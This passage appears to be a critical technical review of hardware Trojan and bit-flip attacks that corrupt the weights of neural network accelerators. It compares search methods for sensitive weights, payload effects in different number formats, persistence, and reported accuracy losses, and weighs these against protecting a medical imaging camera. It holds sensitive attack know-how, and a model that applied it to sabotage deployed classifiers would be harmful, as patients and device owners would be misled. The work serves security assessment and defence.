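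Some of the figures are inconsistent. The text gives a 15% increase in selected weights when the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.1 points, but the table shows a 35% increase. The 37.4 points for "small models" is also the average for both attacks across all five tests, including the one with 220,000 cancer images. It is hard to tell which networks the times refer to.

### Weights that the search can miss

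Increasing the initial group size from 100 to 200 weights reduced the number of selected weights from 6.2 to 5.1 and the loss of accuracy from 37.4 to 32.0 points. The most likely explanation is that the weights in a group affect one another. If the damage from each weight added to the damage from the others, any group containing a weight that lowers accuracy by more than 0.5 points would pass the threshold, and the initial group size would affect only the running time.

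The effects of flipping the signs of several weights can cancel out. If a neuron has weights of 3 and −2 and both its inputs are 1, its total is 1. Flipping the sign of the 3 changes the total to −5, but flipping both signs changes it only to −1. SBWS flips a whole group of weights at once, so it could discard a sensitive weight because another weight in the group offsets its effect. Galil and colleagues describe this cancellation in the small grids of weights that detect edges in an image. These grids have positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a second flip in the same grid can undo part of the damage from the first.

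Weights can also compensate for each other. Suppose two weights help detect the same edge, and zeroing either one lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, while zeroing both lowers it by 6. A group containing both passes the threshold, but if the next split separates them, SBWS discards both halves. If they start in different groups, SBWS never tests them together.

Frman and colleagues acknowledge that SBWS may miss combinations of weights from different initial groups. They argue that corrupting the selected weights will still do a lot of damage, because changes in early layers spread through the whole network. That is a reasonable argument for an attacker, who needs only one harmful set, but the camera company needs to know about all of them. If it protects only the six weights on an SBWS list, an attacker could still corrupt a harmful pair that the search never tested.

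### Random weights as a baseline

Frman and colleagues compared SBWS with a random choice of the same number of weights to check that the selection matters. Zeroing the weights chosen by SBWS lowered accuracy by an average of 26.7 points, compared with 9.3 for random weights. They do not report the same comparison for sign flips. They also did not compare SBWS with a ranking by gradient or by size, which would have shown whether the extra measurements are worth making.

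The 9.3-point drop is surprisingly large for 4 to 12 randomly chosen weights. Galil and colleagues tested 48 networks and found that in many of them even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently lower accuracy. The networks in the SBWS experiments may be very small, or Frman and colleagues may have altered more weights than they counted. The SBWS paper's main results list "neurons attacked", but its comparison with random choice labels the same numbers as weights. A neuron that receives every pixel of a Fashion-MNIST image has 784 weights, so attacking one neuron could alter hundreds of weights.

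The results are also likely to be biased, because Frman and colleagues chose the weights and scored the attack on the same validation data, though they claim that this makes the assessment unbiased. A search through thousands of weights favours those whose corruption happens to lower accuracy most on these examples, and part of that drop won't recur on new ones.

The size of the bias depends on the amount of data. One of the five tests uses the records of 303 heart patients instead of images. In 20% of them, or 61 records, one changed answer is worth 1.6 points, so a single extra error puts a weight on the list. In 20% of the roughly 900 photographs of dates, or about 180, one answer is worth 0.56 points, which is also above the threshold. For Fashion-MNIST, 20% of the 70,000 images is 14,000, so a weight must cause more than 70 extra errors to be listed, and chance matters much less. An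 assessor can remove the bias by choosing weights on half of the data and measuring the damage on the other half.

### Progressive bit search

Research on memory faults had produced a search that needs less computation seven years earlier. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) uses gradients to make a shortlist and then measures the effect of each candidate. The attacker flips bits of 8-bit weights in DRAM instead of altering the chip, but the search works on a copy of the network and doesn't depend on how the attacker later changes the weights.

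Progressive bit search calculates a gradient for every stored bit from a small sample of images. Each gradient includes the bit's place value, so it reflects how far flipping the bit would move the weight. In each layer, the search temporarily flips the bit with the largest gradient, records the loss and restores the bit. It then permanently flips whichever of these bits raised the loss most and repeats the process with new gradients.

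The search reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than 1%. For the network's 18 main layers, 13 rounds take about 234 measurements of the loss, each on 256 images. The first pass of SBWS on the same network would take about 116,000 measurements of accuracy. Rakin and colleagues didn't need labels either, since they used the clean network's predictions instead.

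Recalculating the gradients after each flip lets the search account for earlier flips. In one run on a 56-layer network, it made 23 flips but left only 21 bits changed, because it flipped one bit and later flipped it back. The search can still miss the best combination of flips, because it normally evaluates one flip at a time. In *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023), the search tries combinations of two or more flips in rounds where no single flip raises the loss.

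The result also varies with the images used in the search. Rakin and colleagues ran the search five times on an 8-bit ResNet-32, each time with a new random sample of 128 CIFAR-10 images. Reducing accuracy to about chance level took between 8 and 31 bit flips. An assessor who ranks the weights on only one sample could easily get an unusually good or bad list.

The ranking also depends on the attacker's aim and means. In *TBT*, also from 2019, Rakin, He and Fan used gradients to find the last-layer neurons with the most influence on one chosen class, because they wanted a backdoor that left general accuracy almost unchanged. *DeepHammer* (2020) describes a search that ranks the bits and then skips those that Rowhammer can't flip in the particular memory chip. A Trojan designer would also have to skip weights that the added circuit can't reach.

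It is still standard to assume that attackers use progressive bit search, and *BARE-AI* (2026) names it in its threat model. Recent attacks on language models also narrow down the candidates before measuring their effects. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes one called GenBFA, which finds the most critical layer and then perturbs subsets of its weights. GenBFA resembles SBWS, except that it searches one layer instead of all of them. In *Invisible Hands* (2025), the attacker picks a layer, scores each weight in it, and tests the highest-scoring candidates one by one.

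### Rankings that need no data

The method of Galil and colleagues selects the weights with the largest absolute values in the first ten layers, without making the measurements. In a convolutional network, it selects at most one weight from each grid. Absolute value can replace the formula $2hw^2$ if the curvature is about the same throughout a layer, which Galil and colleagues say is common in early convolutional layers.

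Choosing weights by size works poorly unless the search is restricted to early layers. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact network for phones, the largest weights are mostly in later layers, and flipping the signs of the five largest removed only 0.39% of its original accuracy. When the search was limited to the first ten layers, one flip removed 93.9%. Limiting it to the first layer worked less well, with one flip removing 59.5% and two removing 53.7%, another sign that flips can cancel out.

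A more elaborate version runs the network forwards and backwards once on random noise and adds a gradient-based estimate to each weight's size. With either version, flipping the signs of ten weights made 43 of the 48 networks lose more than 60% of their original accuracy.

Most of these experiments used 32-bit weights, but Galil and colleagues also compared search methods on 8-bit networks. The table gives the number of flips and the share of the original accuracy they removed. MobileNet-V2 is a small network for phones, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, the design that language models also use.

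| Search | Data | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-V2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search (Rakin and colleagues) | A sample of images | 5 flips, 99.7% | 3 flips, 99.8% | 10 flips, 90.9% |
| ZeBRA | Artificial images | 5 flips, 99.7% | 2 flips, 99.7% | 10 flips, 45.8% |
| Largest weights in early layers (Galil and colleagues) | None | 8 flips, 99.7% | 2 flips, 99.8% | 5 flips, 99.3% |
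| The same, with one pass on noise | Random noise | 1 flip, 99.4% | 2 flips, 99.9% | 4 flips, 99.1% |

(For progressive bit search on ResNet-50, the paper's text gives 11 flips instead of 5.) On ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2, the searches without real images do about as well as the one with images. On the transformer, both versions of Galil and colleagues' method need fewer flips than progressive bit search, while ZeBRA does much less damage with the same number of flips. Galil and colleagues ran these tests of their own method.

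The focus on early layers has some independent support. *SPINE* (2026), a study of quantised networks on microcontrollers, found that the layers nearest the input largely determine when a network fails as bit errors accumulate. It recommends protecting those layers first, at least when the weights are not tightly packed in memory.

The pattern isn't universal. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) simulated faults in individual neurons of networks that communicate by pulses, and measured the loss of accuracy. In its MNIST network, the proposed target was a neuron in the fourth layer, whose failure lowered accuracy by 89.29%. In another network, the worst neuron in the third layer did more damage than the worst in the first. Some neurons did no harm when they fell silent but lowered accuracy when they fired constantly. A ranking made for zeroing weights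 may therefore be wrong for flipping their signs, and an assessor should rank the weights separately for each.

An attacker might be able to find the sensitive weights without knowing the target's exact weights. According to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), the attacker in *Invisible Hands* ranks the weights of a public language model with the same architecture and flips the same bits in the target. If this also works for image classifiers, a company that adapts a public network to its own images can't count on keeping the positions of the sensitive weights secret.

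### Making a list of weights to protect

The owner doesn't know which ranking an attacker will use, so a useful list of weights to protect has to include those that other methods would choose. Galil and colleagues tested this by protecting the weights their method ranked highest, then attacking with progressive bit search, using up to ten bit flips. ResNet-18 lost an average of 88.87% of its accuracy without protection, but none when 1% of its weights were protected. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.30% with the same share protected, so progressive bit search found damaging weights that weren't on the list.

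For the camera, it would make sense to combine the methods. The company could shortlist weights by gradient, by curvature and by size in the early layers, then zero or flip each one in a simulation of the 8-bit network. It should measure the damage on images not used for the shortlist, test pairs of weights as well as single ones, and repeat the work after each network update.

The company could also test a random sample of the unlisted weights. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) describes a framework called SFI4NN that uses statistical sampling to estimate how sensitive large networks are to faults. If the company corrupted 3,000 unlisted weights one at a time and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the unlisted weights are sensitive by themselves. A network of a million weights could still contain almost 1,000 sensitive weights that aren't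 on the list.

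## What the Trojan does to a weight

The harm from corrupting a sensitive weight depends on the value the Trojan gives it. Zeroing the weight removes its contribution to a sum, while flipping its sign reverses that contribution. A payload can also flip or force a single stored bit, usually the leftmost, and the new value then depends on the chip's number format. A slower payload changes the weight in small steps while the device is in use.

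### What the top bit is worth

Floating-point numbers have a separate bit for the sign. In the common 32-bit format this is the top bit, the next eight bits hold an exponent, and the last 23 hold a fraction. The number 5 is 1.25 × 2², and flipping its sign bit gives −5.

Flipping an exponent bit can change a number much more than flipping a fraction bit. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) give the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, a number with 38 digits. Flipping the 16th bit of the fraction only changes it to 0.15625828. The effect also depends on the starting value. In a weight of 5, the highest exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it gives a number extremely close to 0.

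Hong and colleagues flipped every bit of small image classifiers, one at a time, and found that mainly flips in the exponent bits did serious damage. Galil and colleagues consider sign flips usually the strongest attack on image classifiers, but their test was different because they first picked out the few weights where a sign flip matters.

Accelerators that use 8-bit integers normally store them in two's complement, in which the top bit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101 and −5 is 11111011. Flipping the top bit turns 5 into −123 and −5 into 123. Forcing the top bit to 1 also turns 5 into −123, but it leaves −5 unchanged because that bit is already 1. Changing only the sign, as from 5 to −5, requires inverting all eight bits and adding 1.

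Suppose a neuron has weights of 5, −5 and 3, and its inputs are 2, 1 and 3. Its total is 10 − 5 + 9 = 14. The table shows the total after a Trojan alters either the 5 or the −5.

| Change | 5 becomes | New total | −5 becomes | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 19 |
| Floating-point sign bit flipped | −5 | −6 | 5 | 24 |
| Floating-point sign bit forced to 1 | −5 | −6 | −5 | 14 |
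| Top bit of 8-bit integer flipped | −123 | −242 | 123 | 142 |
| Top bit of 8-bit integer forced to 1 | −123 | −242 | −5 | 14 |

Flipping a weight's sign changes it by twice its magnitude, but flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer weight always changes it by 128. Small weights can therefore be good targets for a top-bit flip, even though flipping their signs would do little. An assessor who ranks weights by flipping signs in software could miss these targets.

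In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) studied which bits progressive bit search chooses in 8-bit networks. They ran the search 100 times on ResNet-18, with ten flips each time. Of the 1,000 flips, 860 hit weights between −32 and 0, and 897 changed a weight's top bit from 1 to 0, which turns a negative weight positive. On the smaller ResNet-20, the figures were 595 and 666. The fact that most weights are small doesn't explain the preference for negative ones.

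The likely reason is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with 0. Inputs from an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, so a large positive weight can produce a huge total that passes to the next layer, while a large negative weight can at worst make the neuron output 0. A payload that forces the top bit to 1 can't make a negative weight positive, so it can't make the flips that the search chose most often.

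### Removing a contribution and reversing it

Flipping a weight's sign changes the neuron's total twice as much as zeroing the weight, and its effect on the loss can be more than twice as large. For a fully trained network, the curvature formula used to rank weights gives a loss increase of about $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ for zeroing and $2hw^2$ for a sign flip, which is four times as large. In the earlier two-class example, zeroing the weight of 2.0 lowers the margin from 2.1 to 0.1. The classifier still gives the right answer, and the loss rises by 0.53, compared with 1.92 for the sign flip.

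Frman and colleagues give a similar explanation. Other parts of the network can partly make up for a missing contribution, but a reversed contribution also works against them. In the one test where they altered equal numbers of neurons both ways, zeroing lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points and flipping signs lowered it by 31.7. They add that sign flips invert the gradients used in training. An accelerator that only classifies images computes no gradients, so this can't explain the damage.

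The *RADAR* experiments also suggest that networks tolerate zeroed weights much better than weights corrupted to large values. Ten bit flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.79% to 0.18%. Li and colleagues then zeroed every group of 128 weights in which they detected a flip, which restored accuracy to 66.33%. This removed up to 1,280 weights, most of them undamaged. However, zeroing a few large, sensitive weights could do more harm, since these groups were not chosen for their sensitivity and most of the attacked weights were close to 0 before the attack.

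A sign flip is not always worse when several weights change together. For two weights that feed the same sum, Galil and colleagues give the average squared change in the sum after both signs flip:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\Delta y)^2] = 4\left(w_1^2\,\Sigma_{11} + w_2^2\,\Sigma_{22} + 2\,w_1 w_2\,\Sigma_{12}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma_{11}$ and $\Sigma_{22}$ measure how much each input varies, and $\Sigma_{12}$ measures how closely they vary together. For example, the weights could be 2 and −2, and the inputs could each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, as neighbouring pixels might have. Flipping one sign then changes the sum by an average squared amount of 16, while flipping both gives 3.2. Zeroing one weight gives 4, so in this case it disturbs the sum more than flipping both signs.

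### How later layers spread or absorb the error

Suppose the neuron with weights 5, −5 and 3 is in the microscope camera. The next layer adds 10 to the neuron's output to get the score for "healthy", and the score for "cancerous" is 11. With the clean weights, the score for "healthy" is 24, so the camera correctly classifies the image as healthy.

If the Trojan zeroes the weight of 5, the later layer still scores "healthy" higher, by 14 to 11. If the Trojan flips the weight's sign, the total becomes −6, which ReLU turns into 0, and "healthy" loses by 10 to 11. Changing the weight to −123 has the same result, because ReLU also turns −242 into 0. Changing the −5 to 123 raises the "healthy" score to 152. The answer for this image stays right, but the camera would probably call many cancerous samples healthy.

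Hong and colleagues found some evidence that ReLU absorbs errors. They counted a weight or bias as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits removed more than 10% of the network's original accuracy. In a small MNIST network with ReLU, 50% of the weights and biases were vulnerable. With PReLU, a variant that lets scaled-down negative totals through, the share rose to 99%. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, ReLU6, which also caps outputs at 6, reduced the share from 47% to 3%. Batch normalisation did not help, possibly because its statistics are fixed after training and do not adjust to a corrupted weight.

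An error in an early layer has more chances to spread because more layers follow it. Frman and colleagues argue that later layers can greatly amplify the error, but their formula for a neuron only shows that the error is passed on. Whether the error grows depends on the weights and functions it passes through.

Galil and colleagues describe an upper limit on how much later layers can amplify an error. If each of three later layers can at most double the difference between two inputs, together they can make an error at most eight times larger. The error may grow less than this or even shrink, so Galil and colleagues use the limit to motivate targeting early layers and rely on experiments for evidence.

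In experiments, many networks had most of their damaging bits in early layers, but the pattern depends on how the layers connect. In VGG and AlexNet, where each layer feeds only the next, *DeepHammer* found most of them in earlier layers. In ResNets, whose shortcuts carry values past some layers, it found most of them near the beginning and the end.

Galil and colleagues compared small and large versions of five families of image classifiers and found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability. They also flipped the sign of one weight in the part of an object detector that extracts visual features. In one example, the detector still outlined a dog accurately but mislabeled it, so some of the information had survived in later layers.

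### Whether the SBWS payload matches its experiments

In their sign-flip experiments, Frman and colleagues multiplied the selected weights by −1 in software. They describe the hardware payload in one passage as setting the top bit of the weight's register to 1, and in another as inverting the top bit of a floating-point weight.

On a floating-point accelerator, inverting the top bit, which holds the sign, reproduces the software experiment. Forcing that bit to 1 does so only for positive weights, because negative weights already have a 1 there. If positive and negative weights are equally common, the chance that all five weights in a list are positive is 1 in 32. Frman and colleagues don't report the signs of the weights they selected, so we can't tell how much of the measured damage forcing the bit to 1 would cause.

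On an accelerator that stores weights as 8-bit two's complement integers, neither payload negates the weight: a 2 would become −126 instead of −2. The published results therefore don't predict what the Trojan would do to such a chip, and the damage could be greater.

The zeroing experiments match the proposed hardware more closely, because resetting every bit of a weight to 0 gives the number 0 in both formats. The exception is a quantised network that uses an offset. If a stored 128 represents a weight of 0, for example, a reset register represents a large negative weight.

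Errors in the preprint's worked example are another reason for caution. It lists six weights of a tiny network alongside 64-bit patterns that don't match them. For example, the pattern next to 6.08 encodes about 3.57. Five of the six patterns also have identical second halves, which is very unlikely for weights learned in training. The sign bits are correct, and these patterns don't affect the accuracy experiments, but nobody seems to have checked the example against a real number format.

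Frman and colleagues acknowledge that quantisation "may mitigate the impact by reducing bit-flip sensitivity", and that flipping a sign in a heavily quantised network could do more or less harm than usual. They maintain that the basic attack still works in any number format, and suggest testing it on NVIDIA Jetson and Google Coral, two commercial platforms for small devices.

Hong and colleagues found that either quantising an MNIST network or reducing its weights to one bit each lowered the share of vulnerable parameters from 50% to between 1% and 2%. But quantisation alone is not enough protection, because an attacker needs only a few vulnerable parameters, as Rakin and colleagues showed with the 13 bit flips in their 8-bit ResNet-18.

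### How long the change lasts

A weight of −123 has the same effect on a sum whether a Trojan or a memory fault caused it, which fits what Clements and Lao expected. But how long the harm lasts can differ greatly, depending on where the weight changes and whether a clean copy later replaces it.

In the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, a weight in the first layer is used in 900 sums per image. Suppose the accelerator loads that weight once per image, keeps it in a register for all 900 sums, and then loads the next weight. The table shows the effect of a Trojan that acts for one clock cycle.

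| Place of the change | What it affects | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| External memory | Every image from then on | When the owner reloads the network |
| On-chip buffer | The current image, and later ones if the weights stay in the buffer | When new data overwrites the weight |
| Register next to the multiplier | Up to 900 sums for one image | When the next weight arrives |
| Path between register and multiplier | One sum | Immediately |

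A Trojan that stays active can corrupt a weight each time the weight arrives. The traffic-sign Trojan of Warnecke and colleagues does this, and its harm ends as soon as it becomes inactive. A Trojan that alters a stored copy of the weight can continue to cause harm after it stops acting.

The two versions of the SBWS payload also differ in how long the weight stays wrong. One version sets or resets a register, so the stored value stays wrong until the accelerator writes to the register again. The other acts between the register and the multiplier, so the weight is correct again once the trigger ends. Frman and colleagues don't specify how long the change should last.

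The reported accuracy figures depend on the damage lasting, because the researchers altered the weights in software and then classified the whole validation set. They estimate that the trigger fires on 1 in 100,000 inputs. If the damage affected only those inputs, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.001 percentage points, even if the classifier got every one of them wrong.

Ahmed and colleagues tested periodic and persistent triggers on an FPGA board, combining them with three payloads, which swap class scores, add to the biases in the last layer or subtract from them. The choice of trigger greatly affects average accuracy. If a classifier is right 90% of the time normally and 50% of the time under attack, a persistent Trojan lowers accuracy to 50% once it fires, while a periodic one that affects every tenth image lowers the average only to 86%.

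### Gradual weight drift

A Trojan can also start with a change too small to matter and then increase it. Grimsholm and colleagues describe six Trojans that "gradually degrade accuracy over time" by altering a network's parameters. They tested the Trojans on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, running on an FPGA. The lowest final accuracy was 15.2%.

IEEE describes a slow corruption of the weights and includes a diagram of "weight perturbation Trojans", but gives no step size or schedule. It is unclear from the public accounts whether all six Trojans alter weights or how many images the classifier processes before accuracy falls noticeably. Grimsholm and Westergren also wrote a thesis on the subject at Halmstad in 2025, which a proposal for a follow-up project cites.

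In their original project proposal, *Resilience of ML Hardware Accelerators Against Accuracy Degrading Trojans*, Fazeli and Patooghy planned to study attacks on weights, biases and feature maps, and to find out how fast accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The proposal doesn't show which of these the finished Trojans targeted or how fast they lowered accuracy.

In the camera example, small steps could add up. Suppose a Trojan lowers the weight of 5 by 1 at regular intervals. The weight reaches 0 after five steps, the same value as zeroing it, and −5 after ten, the same value as flipping its sign. The neuron's total falls by 2 at each step, so "healthy" still wins by 12 to 11 after six steps but loses by 10 to 11 after the seventh.

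Other images have different margins, so their answers change at different steps and accuracy across the whole set falls gradually. The early steps may have little effect. If the network is fully trained and the curvature stays about the same, the rise in the loss grows with the square of the total change, so ten steps raise the loss about 100 times as much as one. Once many images are close to changing answers, a few more steps could lower accuracy quickly.

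Drift also needs memory. If the weights stay on the chip, the Trojan can repeatedly alter the stored value. LeNet-5 is small enough for this, since the version that Hong and colleagues tested has only 61,706 parameters, or about 62 kilobytes at 8 bits each. If the accelerator loads clean weights for every image, the Trojan must instead keep track of the accumulated change and reapply it each time.

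Turning the device off may undo the drift, because registers and SRAM lose their contents without power. The camera would then start again with clean weights unless the Trojan had saved its progress elsewhere. If a company restarts its cameras every morning, a slow drift might never get far enough to matter, but the drift would have much more time in a camera that runs for months.

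## How much accuracy is lost in the published experiments

Corrupting a few sensitive weights can cut a small image classifier's accuracy from about 90% to little better than guessing. Frman and colleagues reported a drop this large in software, and Grimsholm and colleagues measured one on an FPGA. The loss varies a lot between networks, and some published figures are hard to compare.

### Accuracy before and after SBWS

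Frman and colleagues tested multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and convolutional networks (CNNs). In an MLP, every neuron takes inputs from the whole previous layer, as in the digit network of *FINN-Tro*. The researchers trained both types on Fashion-MNIST, a public set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They also trained CNNs on photographs of seven varieties of date fruit and on tissue patches with or without cancer.

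In the fifth test, an MLP predicted whether a patient had heart disease from a table of 13 facts, such as age, sex and cholesterol, rather than from images.

| Test | Clean accuracy | After zeroing (neurons altered) | After sign flips (neurons altered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, dates | 91.1% | 65% (7) | 54% (3) |
| MLP, heart patients | 89% | 56% (4) | 47% (2) |
| MLP, clothing | 88.7% | 83% (12) | 57% (12) |
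| CNN, clothing | 92.7% | 56% (6) | 12.8% (2) |
| CNN, tissue | 91.9% | 59.8% (5) | 42.27% (6) |

Zeroing weights lowered accuracy by an average of 26.7 percentage points, and flipping their signs lowered it by 48.1. Without the results for heart patients, the averages are nearly the same, at 25.2 and 49.6 points. Leaving out only the CNN for clothing, which lost 79.9 points to sign flips, lowers the average for sign flips to 40.1.

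The MLP that classifies clothing lost only 5.7 points of accuracy to zeroing. Frman and colleagues suggest that it takes more changes to lower accuracy on greyscale images with widely distributed features. But the CNN lost 36.7 points on the same images with half as many altered neurons, so the images can't be the whole explanation. The type of network probably matters more, because a convolutional weight can be used in hundreds of sums per image, while each MLP weight is used in only one.

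The tissue network is the closest match to the microscope camera. Its accuracy fell to 59.8% after zeroing, but that doesn't show how many cancers it missed. If 60% of the patches were healthy, a network that labeled every patch healthy would score 60% and miss every cancer. Frman and colleagues don't report the share of healthy patches or separate counts of missed cancers and false alarms. The camera company would need both counts to judge the harm to patients.

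### Comparing losses between tests

Percentage points are a poor way to compare these tests because the networks have different numbers of classes. A two-class network that starts at 92% can lose only 42 points before it does no better than a coin toss, whereas a ten-class network can lose 82. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that the attack removes:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

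A value of 0 means the attack did no harm, and 1 means the network does no better than guessing. Chance level for seven equally common varieties of date is 14.3%, so zeroing removed (91.1 − 65) / (91.1 − 14.3), or 0.34, of the date network's above-chance accuracy.

| Test | Chance level, if classes are equally common | Share lost to zeroing | Share lost to sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, dates | 14.3% | 0.34 | 0.48 |
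| MLP, heart patients | 50% | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| MLP, clothing | 10% | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| CNN, clothing | 10% | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| CNN, tissue | 50% | 0.77 | 1.18 |

This changes the order of the results. Under zeroing, the clothing CNN lost the most percentage points but kept more than half of its above-chance accuracy. The tissue network lost fewer points but kept less than a quarter of its above-chance accuracy.

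A share above 1 means the network did worse than guessing. After the sign flips, the tissue network was right only 42.27% of the time, so reversing all its answers would have made it right 57.73% of the time. Most likely, it assigned nearly every patch to the less common class.

Unequal class sizes also change the baseline. If 60% of the tissue patches were healthy, always answering "healthy" would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Against that 60% baseline, zeroing would already have removed all of the network's useful accuracy. An assessor therefore needs to know the share of each class in the test data as well as the number of classes.

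Galil and colleagues use a different measure, which divides the lost accuracy by the original accuracy and ignores chance. Ignoring chance makes almost no difference for ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because chance level there is 0.1%. It can be misleading when there are only two classes. A tissue network that fell from 91.9% to 50% would have lost only 46% of its original accuracy, even though it would be no better than random guessing.

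### Small samples and inconsistent counts

The heart network's test set has only 61 patients. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, the usual approximate 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ = 0.56 and $n$ = 61, the margin is about 12 points, so the network's accuracy on similar patients could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 68%. The drop from 89% is too large to be sampling error. But the test can't establish that sign flips are worse than zeroing, since the results of 56% and 47% differ by only five or six patients. It also can't establish that the network does worse than guessing.

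Frman and colleagues report that their results had a standard deviation of less than 2% over five runs. The runs probably all used the same patients, because an accuracy of about 56% would typically vary by 6 points from run to run if each run used a new random set of 61 patients. If so, the low variation doesn't reduce the margin of error.

They also report a significance test with a p-value below 0.01, based on ten runs per model instead of five. The test is good evidence that accuracy fell, which there was already little doubt about, but it doesn't give a more precise estimate of how much it fell.

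The other samples are larger. The number of date photographs is unclear, because the results table lists 900 for training and 300 for testing, while the text gives about 900 in total. With 300 test images, the 65% accuracy after zeroing would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with at most 1 point for clothing and tissue. These margins don't account for the bias from using the same data to choose the weights and score the attack.

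A bigger problem is that the number of altered weights is unclear. According to the text, the accuracy of the clothing CNN collapsed after only two weights were flipped. But the results table lists two neurons, which could have anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand weights, depending on the layer. For the MLP, 12 neurons in the first layer would have 9,408 weights. An assessor can't use these results to estimate how many weights a Trojan must reach or how many the owner must protect.

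The same uncertainty affects the comparison with earlier Trojans. Frman and colleagues list an average of 6.8 modifications for zeroing and 5 for sign flips, which are the average neuron counts. They compare these with 32 modifications for the memory Trojan of Zhao and colleagues and conclude that SBWS does more damage per change. That conclusion could easily be wrong if each neuron counted represents hundreds of modified weights.

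Frman and colleagues list an average accuracy drop of 30% for the memory Trojan, but Zhao and colleagues reported a loss of more than 90% of the original accuracy. Another baseline, a 28% drop, comes from a 2025 paper that Frman and colleagues elsewhere describe as focusing on defence. Their baseline for random changes is also inconsistent, at 9.3 points in one table and 12% to 20% in the text. The papers used different networks, data and payloads, so the methods can't be ranked fairly by average drop.

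A fair comparison of the attacks would use the same trained network, the same test images and the same number of altered weights for each. Frman and colleagues compared only SBWS and random weight selection this way, and only when the altered weights were set to zero.

### Results measured on an FPGA

Frman and colleagues ran their accuracy tests on a computer with a graphics card. They say they avoided real hardware so as not to cause harm. Their figures therefore show how a network responds to a given change in its weights, but not whether the proposed circuit can make that change.

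Grimsholm and colleagues put their Trojans on a real device, a Xilinx Zybo Z7-20 FPGA board running the LeNet-5 classifier. Their abstract reports a final accuracy of 15.2% and a loss of up to 83.6 percentage points. If both figures refer to the same Trojan, the clean network had an accuracy of 98.8%, which would be normal for LeNet-5 on handwritten digits. Chance accuracy with ten classes is 10%, so the Trojan would have removed 94% of the above-chance accuracy.

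This result is the best direct evidence that a Trojan designed around sensitive weights can make a classifier nearly useless on a working accelerator. The circuit had to alter the parameters in the accelerator's number format, and the changes had to last long enough to affect the classifier's predictions, whereas a software test can skip both requirements.

The evidence is still narrow because it comes from a single small network. The abstract gives the worst result, but not the results of the other Trojans or how many weights were altered. IEEE describes the aim as a significant loss from minimal changes, but also gives no number. It is therefore unclear whether the accuracy fell to 15.2% after changes to a few weights or many.

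### Large losses without ranking weights

A Trojan can ruin accuracy without targeting sensitive weights. Ahmed and colleagues reduced the accuracy of two small networks on an FPGA to about chance by altering the class scores. The attack in *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* corrupts a neuron instead.

In a spiking network, where neurons communicate by pulses, the Trojan makes one neuron fire constantly. On an FPGA, this reduced the accuracy of a network that recognises the four suits of playing cards from 85% to 25%, the level expected by chance, because the network classified every card as hearts. This fault affects more than a single weight, since the neuron sends false signals to later layers through all its outgoing connections.

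The researchers simulated the same fault in three other networks. The table shows the result for the most damaging neuron in each.

| Task | Classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.19% | 8.90% |
| Hand and arm gestures | 11 | 86.36% | 9.09% |
| Spoken digits (audio) | 20 | 76.59% | 4.51% |

All three ended up at about chance level, but the choice of neuron mattered. In the handwritten-digit network, attacking the most damaging neuron in the second layer lowered accuracy by only 0.61 points. The researchers found the most damaging neurons by testing each one in turn, much as in the exhaustive search for weights. This took about a day for that network's 1,790 neurons. In the card network on the FPGA, they attacked a neuron in the corner of a first-layer feature map and reported no ranking of neurons.

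Other Trojans need no search at all. Odetola, Khalid and colleagues (2021), in *FeSHI*, considered a network divided among several devices, where the attacker builds only some of the middle layers. The attacker never sees the whole network, so can't measure how a change affects its accuracy. The Trojan zeroes randomly chosen intermediate values in one layer, and Odetola and colleagues measured how many it must zero in LeNet:

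| Accuracy lost | Values zeroed in the first convolutional layer | Values zeroed in the second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,008 of 3,456 (29%) | 384 of 1,024 (38%) |
| 50% | 2,304 (67%) | 640 (63%) |
| 90% | 3,168 (92%) | 896 (88%) |

The network lost only 10% of its accuracy when the Trojan randomly erased more than a quarter of the first layer's output. Its accuracy fell close to chance level when about nine-tenths of a layer was erased. Choosing the most important values would probably require fewer changes, but Odetola and colleagues did not test this.

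Weights are an efficient target in a convolutional layer because each one affects many output values. LeNet's first layer produces six channels of 576 values, and each channel depends on one grid of 25 weights. Zeroing those 25 weights would erase the image information in all 576 values, a sixth of the layer's output. A Trojan that altered the output values directly would have to change all 576 to have the same effect.

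The losses in the table apply only to images that activate the Trojan. In tests, one version in LeNet's first layer activated for 10 to 20 images in each set of 200. If LeNet got all of these wrong, its accuracy over the full set would fall by at most 10 points. When comparing Trojans, an assessor should check whether the reported accuracy covers all images or only those affected by the payload.

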